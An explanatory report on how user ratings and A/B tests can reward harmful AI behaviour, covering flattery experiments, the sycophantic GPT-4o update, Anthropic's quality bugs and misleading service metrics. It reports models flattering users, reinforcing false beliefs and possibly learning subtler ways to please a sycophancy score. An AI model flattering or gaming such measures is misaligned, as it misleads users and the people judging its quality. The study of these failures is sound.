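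If a company ran the real-conflict experiment as an A/B test and chose a model by quality ratings or intention to return, it would launch the flattering one. The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 0.27 to 0.66 points).

How much harm the flattery did is less certain. The forum's verdict provides an outside standard for the imagined quarrels, although it reflects the norms of one online community. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to stop apologizing, such as to a partner who mistreated them. The experiments also recorded what people intended to do about the relationship, and people often don't act on their intentions.

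Every reply either endorsed or criticized the participant, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations people had already had with Claude, not ones in which researchers decided what the model would say as part of an experiment. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

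Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming their suspicion that colleagues are spying on them. It might distort their values if they let it decide whether they are a good person, and their actions if they have it write every message to a romantic partner. The researchers called all three "disempowerment potential" because the transcripts rarely showed what the user really valued or went on to do.

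A Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level. That is a loose test, since a conversation that a person rated moderate could count as a match if the model rated it mild or severe.

Anthropic estimated how common the problem was from 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It put severe cases at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, the most common topic. A satisfaction score averaged over all conversations would therefore show little about the topics where the risk is highest.

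To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers separately sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For beliefs, values and actions alike, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

Users gave below-average ratings when the transcript suggested that they had acted or made a judgment against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, gave above-average ratings.

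The method explains part of the fall in approval. The researchers identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and a user who has just called the advice a mistake is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation to say so aren't counted as regretful.

The finding that risky conversations were popular also has weaknesses. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who discuss their private lives might also give higher ratings regardless of what Claude tells them. That can't fully explain the finding, because Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across all topics.

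User approval doesn't automatically shape the next version of an assistant. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so the model did not show the strong bias found in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

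### Students who did not notice that they had learned less

Tutoring allows a firmer test than personal advice because an exam shows what students can do on their own. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

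In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without books, notes or laptops. Only the help available during practice differed between classrooms. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had one of two chat tools. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

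The scores in the table are out of 100. Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool that group used.

| | Books and notes only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would consider both successful, although neither measurably improved what students could do alone.

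At the end of each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base group thought they had learned as much and performed as well as students without AI. The GPT Tutor group thought they had performed better than students without AI, but they had done about the same. A satisfaction survey given then would not have shown the harm from GPT Base, and would have shown a benefit from GPT Tutor that didn't exist.

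The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have AI help. The GPT Base group offered about two minutes more than students without AI, and the GPT Tutor group offered almost four more. AI raised students' scores while they had it, so giving up a few minutes for it could be sensible. These answers are therefore not good evidence for Bastani and colleagues' suggestion that students may overvalue the tools.

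The harm probably came from students using GPT Base to skip the work. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and the tool's answer was correct only 51% of the time. When its reasoning on a practice problem was wrong, students tended to get that problem wrong, but they did no worse on the matching exam problem. If they had absorbed the faulty reasoning, they would probably have repeated it in the exam. They seem to have copied both correct and incorrect answers without learning much from them.

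Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that the study covered one school and one subject, measured only short-term results and took place when chatbots were still a novelty. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school math, which would raise practice scores further but might not help students who copy the answers.

Other students have learned more with AI and judged the benefit fairly well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test right afterward and 5.1 points higher a week later. They also enjoyed the work more, so satisfaction rose along with learning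 in this study.

After the later test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their score, or would have changed it. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated an average gain of 3.8 points, close to the real effect of 5.1. Those who had not been allowed to use it expected a gain of 25.2 points.

The two studies may have found different results because students used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes found that students who mainly asked AI to explain things kept most of their gains on the test. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the Turkish result, in which the tool that readily gave answers was the one that harmed learning.

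Users are therefore sometimes right about their own progress, but a company can't know whether its own users are right until it has compared their beliefs with test results at least once. The company needs this check even when its users are experts, since experienced software developers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up.

### Is it paternalistic to discount the ratings?

If people prefer a flattering assistant, a company that gives them a more critical one seems to be deciding what is good for them. Anthropic's own account of the Claude study partly supports this objection. Users in the worrying conversations took an active part rather than being passively manipulated. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

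Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and note that treating medical professionals as authorities is common and appropriate. They also don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who uses GPS may not miss navigating by the stars, but a doctor who has to catch an AI system's mistakes still needs to know how to diagnose. They warn, too, that an assistant that replaces the user's values with its own can disempower the user, even when the aim is good.

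These are good reasons not to refuse people the comfort or advice they ask for, but weaker reasons to treat a rating as proof that the advice was good. A restaurant can't learn from diners' compliments whether its kitchen is clean, and inspecting the kitchen doesn't overrule anyone's taste in food. Similarly, a company can discount ratings for legal advice and ask a lawyer to check a sample without overruling its users' preferences.

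Launching the highest-rated version isn't a neutral way to let users decide, either. In the experiment on real conflicts, each participant talked to and rated only one model, either a flattering one or a critical one, so nobody chose between the two knowing how each might affect their judgment.

The objection also does not apply when the harm falls on someone else. A user who wants to forge a supervisor's signature may be delighted with an assistant that helps. The company can refuse because the forgery would harm other people, without claiming to know what is best for the user.

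When an answer affects only the user, the company still needs a standard for saying that it failed them despite their approval. Without one, the company would be replacing the user's taste with its own. It could use two standards that come from the user: what they think of the answer later, and what they set out to achieve.

#### The user's later judgment

Users' later judgment is a good standard for the messages that Claude drafted and they regretted sending. They liked the drafts at first and changed their minds after seeing the consequences, without an outsider telling them what to value.

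User approval is a poor measure of an answer's quality if a bad answer also changes how the user judges it. Most Claude users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it showed continued belief rather than regret, and their ratings stayed high. Flattery could have the same effect on someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend. If it leaves them more certain that they were right, they may blame the friend when the friendship ends and remember the advice as wise.

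Later judgment also depends on what people have learned in the meantime. The Turkish students gave their opinions after the exam but before seeing their marks, and the GPT Base group still didn't notice that they had done worse. A school could get better-informed ratings by showing students their marks and the average for classes without AI before asking them to rate the tool.

Users can also be wrong to regret an answer. A considerate message written with an assistant's help may still get an angry reply, and the sender may blame the assistant for what was only bad luck. Users' later judgments are most reliable when they know how things turned out, can compare the result with something else, and have not had their view of the matter changed by the answer itself.

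#### The user's stated goal

If users state a goal in advance, someone else can check whether they reached it, which avoids some of these problems. If a student wants to solve equations alone, an unaided exam is a fair test of the tutor, whatever the student thinks of the tutor.

But students may have other goals. In the Turkish trial, practice and exam scores both counted toward final grades. If they had counted equally, the average GPT Base student would have come out ahead, gaining 13.7 points on practice and losing 5.4 on the exam. The tool worked for a student who only wanted better grades, though it failed by the school's standard, which was that students should learn math. A school is entitled to apply that standard to a tool it deploys for teaching, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant has no comparable authority over an adult who just wants to finish a task.

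Cheng and colleagues apply a similar standard to personal advice. They argue that people seek advice to get a perspective that challenges their biases and reveals their blind spots, so uncritical agreement defeats the purpose. This is convincing when someone wants to know whether they are wrong, but less so when they want sympathy after a terrible day. The assistant could ask which the user wants, and the company could then judge the answer by whether it provided that.

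Goals can also shift during a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs became more distorted as they went on. A user might start by asking whether a colleague dislikes them and end by asking for help exposing a conspiracy. A company that judged the last answer by the last request would count a well-written accusation as a success. The opening question is a better standard, because an accurate answer to it might have been that nothing was wrong.

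When users start with a false belief, the company can't detect the failure from their goal or their later opinion, so it has to check the facts. It can still justify this by what the users themselves want, since people who ask whether something is true generally want a true answer.

An experiment could test whether adults would choose flattery if they fully understood its effects. Researchers could let people discuss a conflict with a flattering model and a non-flattering one, show them how each had changed their view of it, and ask which they wanted to use next time. If most still chose the flattering model, the charge of paternalism would be much harder to answer. If most switched, their original ratings would be a poor guide to what they want.

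## How good numbers outweighed warnings: postmortems and incident reports

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in tests with users, although some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later. Its published postmortem and journalists' later interviews with staff give an unusually full picture of how the company trusted good numbers over a warning.

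### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates such a model by having it respond to prompts, scoring the responses with a set of reward signals, and training the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

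OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which reply has the higher total depends on how much weight approval gets.

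| Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight to approval, both would look safe in separate tests, because the candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one at 0.2. Launching both would move 0.4 of the weight to approval and train the model to flatter.

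OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared them in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

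OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of its launch process.

OpenAI also relies on what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says in its postmortem that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried more about the model's tone and style and some felt that its behavior was slightly off. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss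 sycophancy.

In OpenAI's account, the people who decided on the launch had to weigh a vague unease against good results, but in the employees' account, the company had a specific diagnosis that it could have tested with a small set of prompts. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a test result.

OpenAI decided to launch the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

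Users did like HH, as the A/B test showed, but a slight preference for warmth in thousands of ordinary exchanges could have outweighed the few exchanges in which the model praised a terrible idea.

### The version OpenAI went back to

GG, the late-March update that replaced HH, is a better example of a quiet failure, since HH failed quietly only until its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG anyway because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in math, science and coding. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), prompts have a more limited effect on a model's output than training does. OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering default model, in August.

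OpenAI had received warnings before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The emails were anecdotes, and the company had no figure for how common such conversations were.

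The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The cases can't show how many crises GG or HH caused, because some of these people might have become ill anyway, and OpenAI changed the model several times that year.

OpenAI still treated the return rate as important after the rollback. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to returning users by saying that people come back to a useful product. That is often true, but people also came back more to HH, so OpenAI can't tell from a higher return rate alone whether ChatGPT has become more useful or more flattering.

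Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, blames ChatGPT's flattery on errors in training and evaluation, and rejects the suspicion of some people in the AI industry that OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose. He says that the people who shape model behavior at leading AI companies are not thinking about user retention at all. He may be right about them, but a company that launches the version with the highest return rate is selecting for retention even if those people don't intend it.

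### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might not be enough, because long-term satisfaction could favor flattery too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattered participants were also more inclined to return.

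OpenAI made more specific promises in the fuller postmortem that followed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The GPT-5 system card from August and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) from November allow a partial check.

| Promise in May 2025 | What OpenAI published by November 2025 |
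|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5 |
| Improve A/B tests | Rates of sycophancy (GPT-5) and of poor responses to users in distress (GPT-5.1), measured during A/B tests |
| Let behavior problems block a launch | Tests for mental health and emotional reliance, now part of the standard safety review, but no score that would block a launch |
| Explain the known limitations of smaller updates | A list of the areas where GPT-5.1 did slightly worse |
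| Give more weight to expert spot checks, and sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" test | No mention of either in the GPT-5.1 document |

OpenAI's tests found less sycophancy in GPT-5, but they may overstate the improvement. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which exposes the measure to Goodhart's law. The model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the scoring system detects and to please users in subtler ways. The fall in real traffic is better evidence than the fixed test, although OpenAI doesn't explain how it judged those responses.

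In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65–80% cut in responses that fell short of its standards for users in distress. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on the fixed tests for mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August one. OpenAI launched it and said it would investigate further. The launch didn't break OpenAI's promise to treat behavior as a possible reason to block a launch, since that promise doesn't require blocking a model for every small decline. But OpenAI gave no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how bad a score would have to be to block a launch.

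The A/B measurements for GPT-5.1 were of limited help because the problems are rare. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 out of 800 million. In a test with 10,000 users per version, about 7 users of the old version would show such signs. If the new version raised the rate by half, the count would be 10 or 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 users per version, the counts would be about 70 and 105, and chance would rarely explain the gap. To catch rare harms before launch, a company therefore needs either a much larger A/B test, which exposes more people to the new version, or fixed tests that concentrate on difficult conversations.

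OpenAI has continued to add such tests. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) covers mental health benchmarks, some with simulated users, and the models' performance in cases that real users had flagged.

### Anthropic's users noticed before its tests did

At Anthropic, users twice noticed a decline in quality that the company's own tests had missed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the earlier decline, in August and September 2025, to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes kept the model from considering the most likely next word.

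The routing bug began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. An average over all requests would have hidden how bad the service was for the users who got those runs.

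Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. It had no clear way to match online complaints with recent changes to its systems. Its evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic announced the first fixes in *Model output quality* (2025) and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

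Conventional software tests could complement better evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are routine checks on small pieces of code. Such a test might have caught the word-selection bug before any user saw it.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Yet in the spring of 2026 users again reported a decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

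- On March 4 the company reduced how long Claude Code thinks by default, because long waits had made the program appear frozen.
- On March 26 it tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for an hour by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made earlier choices.
- On April 16 it told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

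These failures were in the software around the model, and Anthropic says that developers who accessed the model directly were not affected. The repeat therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its 2025 promises, but it does support Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument that tests of a model can't establish how a whole product will behave. Many Anthropic employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had, so their own experience was a poor check on what customers were experiencing. The company has since promised that more employees will use the public version.

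*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on April 14, after users had been voicing them for weeks. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

| Failure | Began | Fix or reversal began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (HH) | April 24, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 4 |
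| Claude routing bug | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Claude Code thinks less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code word limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

The change that lasted longest was one Anthropic made deliberately, lowering how much Claude thought by default. Its tests had correctly shown that less thinking would make Claude slightly less capable and much faster, and the company misjudged which of these users would care about more. After the complaints began, it added notices explaining how to turn the setting back up, but most users left it alone. Someone looking only at usage figures could have taken that as approval. Anthropic reversed the change because customers said they preferred the more capable setting.

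User feedback helped cause OpenAI's failure and reveal Anthropic's. The form of the feedback probably explains much of the difference. A thumbs-up rate combines many small reactions and omits the reasons for them. A complaint that includes the conversation gives engineers something to reproduce, and Anthropic credits such reports with helping it find the faults. Users can also see when a programming tool has forgotten its task, but they may mistake flattery for good advice.

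### Why the warnings lost

Overruling a warning can be reasonable. Lambert points out that odd behavior is common in new models and that relying on a qualitative judgment feels risky. If testers have doubts before most launches and most launches go well, a company that held back every release its testers doubted would release very little.

But OpenAI could investigate a warning without cancelling the launch. Suppose one such warning in ten comes before a bad launch, and a week of checking would find the fault. Holding every flagged update for a week is then worthwhile if a bad launch does more harm than ten weeks of delay. OpenAI's postmortem doesn't state how often its testers raise doubts or how often they are right, so outsiders can't make this calculation for HH. The company could make it by keeping a record of warnings and what followed.

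Three well-known studies of organizations offer other explanations. A warning can fail because nobody puts the evidence together, because people get used to the evidence, or because employees do not speak up.

#### Scattered evidence

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into disasters, including the one at Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that disasters have an incubation period, when events that contradict the accepted view of the danger accumulate and nobody understands what they mean. Different groups hold different pieces of the evidence, organizations dismiss complaints from outsiders, and a more familiar problem can draw attention away from the serious one.

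Much of the theory fits GPT-4o. Executives had the strange emails, researchers were studying emotional reliance, and testers felt that something was off. If OpenAI's account of the testing is right, the worry about tone and style was a decoy that drew attention away from the real problem. The theory also fits Anthropic in 2025, when nobody had connected the complaints to the record of server changes.

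The weakness of Turner's theory is that he worked backward from disasters. A large company always has some puzzling emails and uneasy testers, and usually no disaster follows. The theory explains why people miss the important signs but gives little help in identifying them beforehand.

#### Getting used to the problem

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. The shuttle came back safely each time, and engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. No one deliberately broke the rules; the risk became accepted because each decision looked consistent with the ones before it.

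This process requires repetition, so it explains the launch of HH poorly. It fits GG better, because GG remained the default model even after OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged that it was too flattering. It could also happen if a company compares each new model only with the previous one. Ten declines of 2% each would leave a model about 18% worse, even if no single launch looked alarming. OpenAI partly guarded against this by comparing GPT-5.1 with the August model as well as the October one. A fixed minimum score would be a stronger safeguard.

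Another part of the Challenger story resembles HH more closely. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could not quantify his concern and could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Managers decided that this was not enough to stop the launch. OpenAI's testers similarly had only a feeling to set against an A/B test. In both cases the objectors had to prove that there was a problem, when the organization could have asked for proof that there wasn't one. The quantification fixation that Chang and colleagues found would make that harder.

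#### Silence

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often keep concerns to themselves because they believe speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Managers foster this belief when they fear negative feedback or assume they know best.

HH launched even though testers had spoken up. Commonwealth Bank staff also spoke up, and their union disputed the bank's call figures. In 2020, OpenAI looked into Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, and its employees later debated emotional dependence on chatbots in memos and on Slack. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

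The theory may still matter for later launches. If testers learn that a good A/B result always outweighs their doubts, they may stop raising them. The company would then see fewer warnings and might take that as progress. Postmortems are also a biased test of the theory, because where every employee kept quiet, there may be no warning to write about and perhaps no postmortem at all.

The evidence suggests that the burden of proof was a bigger problem in HH's case than scattered information or silence. At least some of the testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who gave them less weight than the numbers. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good, addresses that problem directly. Anthropic would have benefited more from connecting complaints with recent changes.

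### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor guide to how common quiet failures are. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm involving AI systems, mostly from the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor finds incidents by scanning news articles. A failure therefore normally enters either collection only if somebody notices it and somebody publishes it.

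These two filters, noticing and publishing, can make the rarer kind of failure look more common. Suppose there are 100 outages and 1,000 quiet failures in a year. If people notice 90% of the outages and publish half of those, the database gains 45 outages. If they notice 5% of the quiet failures and publish a tenth of those, it gains 5. The database would hold nine outages for every quiet failure, although quiet failures were ten times as common.

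Such databases can still establish that a kind of failure happens, and their detailed entries can show how people discovered it, but they can't show how often it happens. A rising count could mean more failures, more AI in use or more journalists covering AI.

A company's internal records can include incidents that were never made public. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how Microsoft found incidents in its cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. It compares generative AI services, such as those that provide OpenAI's models to businesses, with other services.

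| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents found by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |

At Microsoft, engineers and customers reported almost three times as large a share of incidents in the AI services as in other services. In the AI services, their reports were less often false alarms than the monitors' alerts, while in other services the monitors were slightly more reliable. A human warning about an AI service therefore deserved at least as much trust as an automated one.

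The gap may since have narrowed, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from older kinds of software. Among the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as invented or irrelevant answers, which users often had to report. The records contain only detected incidents, so monitors must have caught less than 61.7% of all failures.

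### What companies have to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reveal failures that would otherwise go unpublished, but they cover only severe cases. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. The Act defines these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems.

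California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law focuses on catastrophic risks and covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

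None of these reporting duties applied yet when OpenAI launched HH. Excessive flattery would not in itself count as an incident under either law. If a flattering model contributed to a suicide or a psychotic episode, the European duty might apply, but someone would first have to discover the case and connect it to the model. Anthropic's bugs, which made Claude worse at its work for weeks, would probably fall outside both laws.

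The California deadline also runs from discovery, so a company never has to report a failure that nobody discovers. A company that starts searching its conversations for signs of distress, as OpenAI has since done, may find incidents it must report, when it could otherwise have truthfully said it knew of none.

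## Calls handled and people helped

Customer service departments keep several counts with similar names. They count a contact as *handled* if the customer gets some service from a person or a machine, and as *contained* if it ends without reaching a human. They count it as *deflected* if the customer uses something cheaper, such as a help page, instead of getting in touch. They count it as *resolved* only if they solve the problem. Companies use these words loosely, and some treat deflection and containment as the same thing.

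Each rate is also calculated over a different group of people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers with a problem, a help page satisfies 120, and another 80 read it and give up. The other 800 open the support bot, but 100 leave before describing their problem. Of the 700 who remain, 420 never reach a human, and the bot solves the problem for 294 of them. Staff take the other 280 and solve the problem for 252.

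| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflected | 200 of the 1,000 with a problem | 20% |
| Handled | 700 of the 800 who opened the bot | 88% |
| Contained | 420 of the 700 who described a problem | 60% |
| Contained, including early exits | 520 of the 800 who opened the bot | 65% |
| Resolved, among contained contacts | 294 of 420 | 70% |
| Resolved by the bot, among all who described a problem | 294 of 700 | 42% |
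| Helped by any route | 666 of the 1,000 with a problem | 67% |

Including early exits raises a company's containment rate from 60% to 65%, so customers who leave in frustration improve the figure. A supplier could truthfully advertise a resolution rate of either 70% or 42% for the same bot. Only the last row shows how many of the people who needed help got it, and few companies can fill it in because they don't know how many people read the help page and gave up.

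### The Social Security phone line

These differences amount to tens of millions of calls on the national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. In July 2025 its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, gave Senator Elizabeth Warren figures showing rapid improvement in phone service. Warren doubted them, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Bisignano agreed to an audit by the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The audit, SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025.

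The agency had moved to a new phone platform in August 2024. The platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation as a whole, including menus for tasks such as replacing a Medicare card, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency's count of callers served rose by 65%, to 68 million.

Automation accounts for more than all of that rise. A 65% increase to 68 million implies that the agency served about 41 million callers in fiscal 2024. Automation served about 3.6 million of them, which leaves 37 to 38 million for staff. Staff served 33 million in fiscal 2025, so the number of callers who spoke to an employee seems to have fallen by more than a tenth while the total rose by 65%. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures come from a different phone system and the auditors did not check them.

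Two other measures, a survey and the average wait, each cover only some of the calls:

| What happened to the call | Calls, fiscal 2025 | Could the caller take the survey? | Does the published average wait include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | No | No |
| An employee answered after the caller held | 9.3 million | Yes | Yes |
| An employee called back | 23.8 million | Yes | Yes, usually as zero |
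| The call or callback fell through | 23 million | No | No |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | No | No |

The audit's summary puts the last two rows together at about 25 million calls that ended without service.

The agency measures containment, counting an automated call as served if the caller gets a response or completes a task and does not go on to an employee. A call would seem to count as served even if the caller hears an accurate answer to the wrong question and hangs up. From May to September 2025, another 3.8 million callers hung up in the automated menus without getting a response or completing a task.

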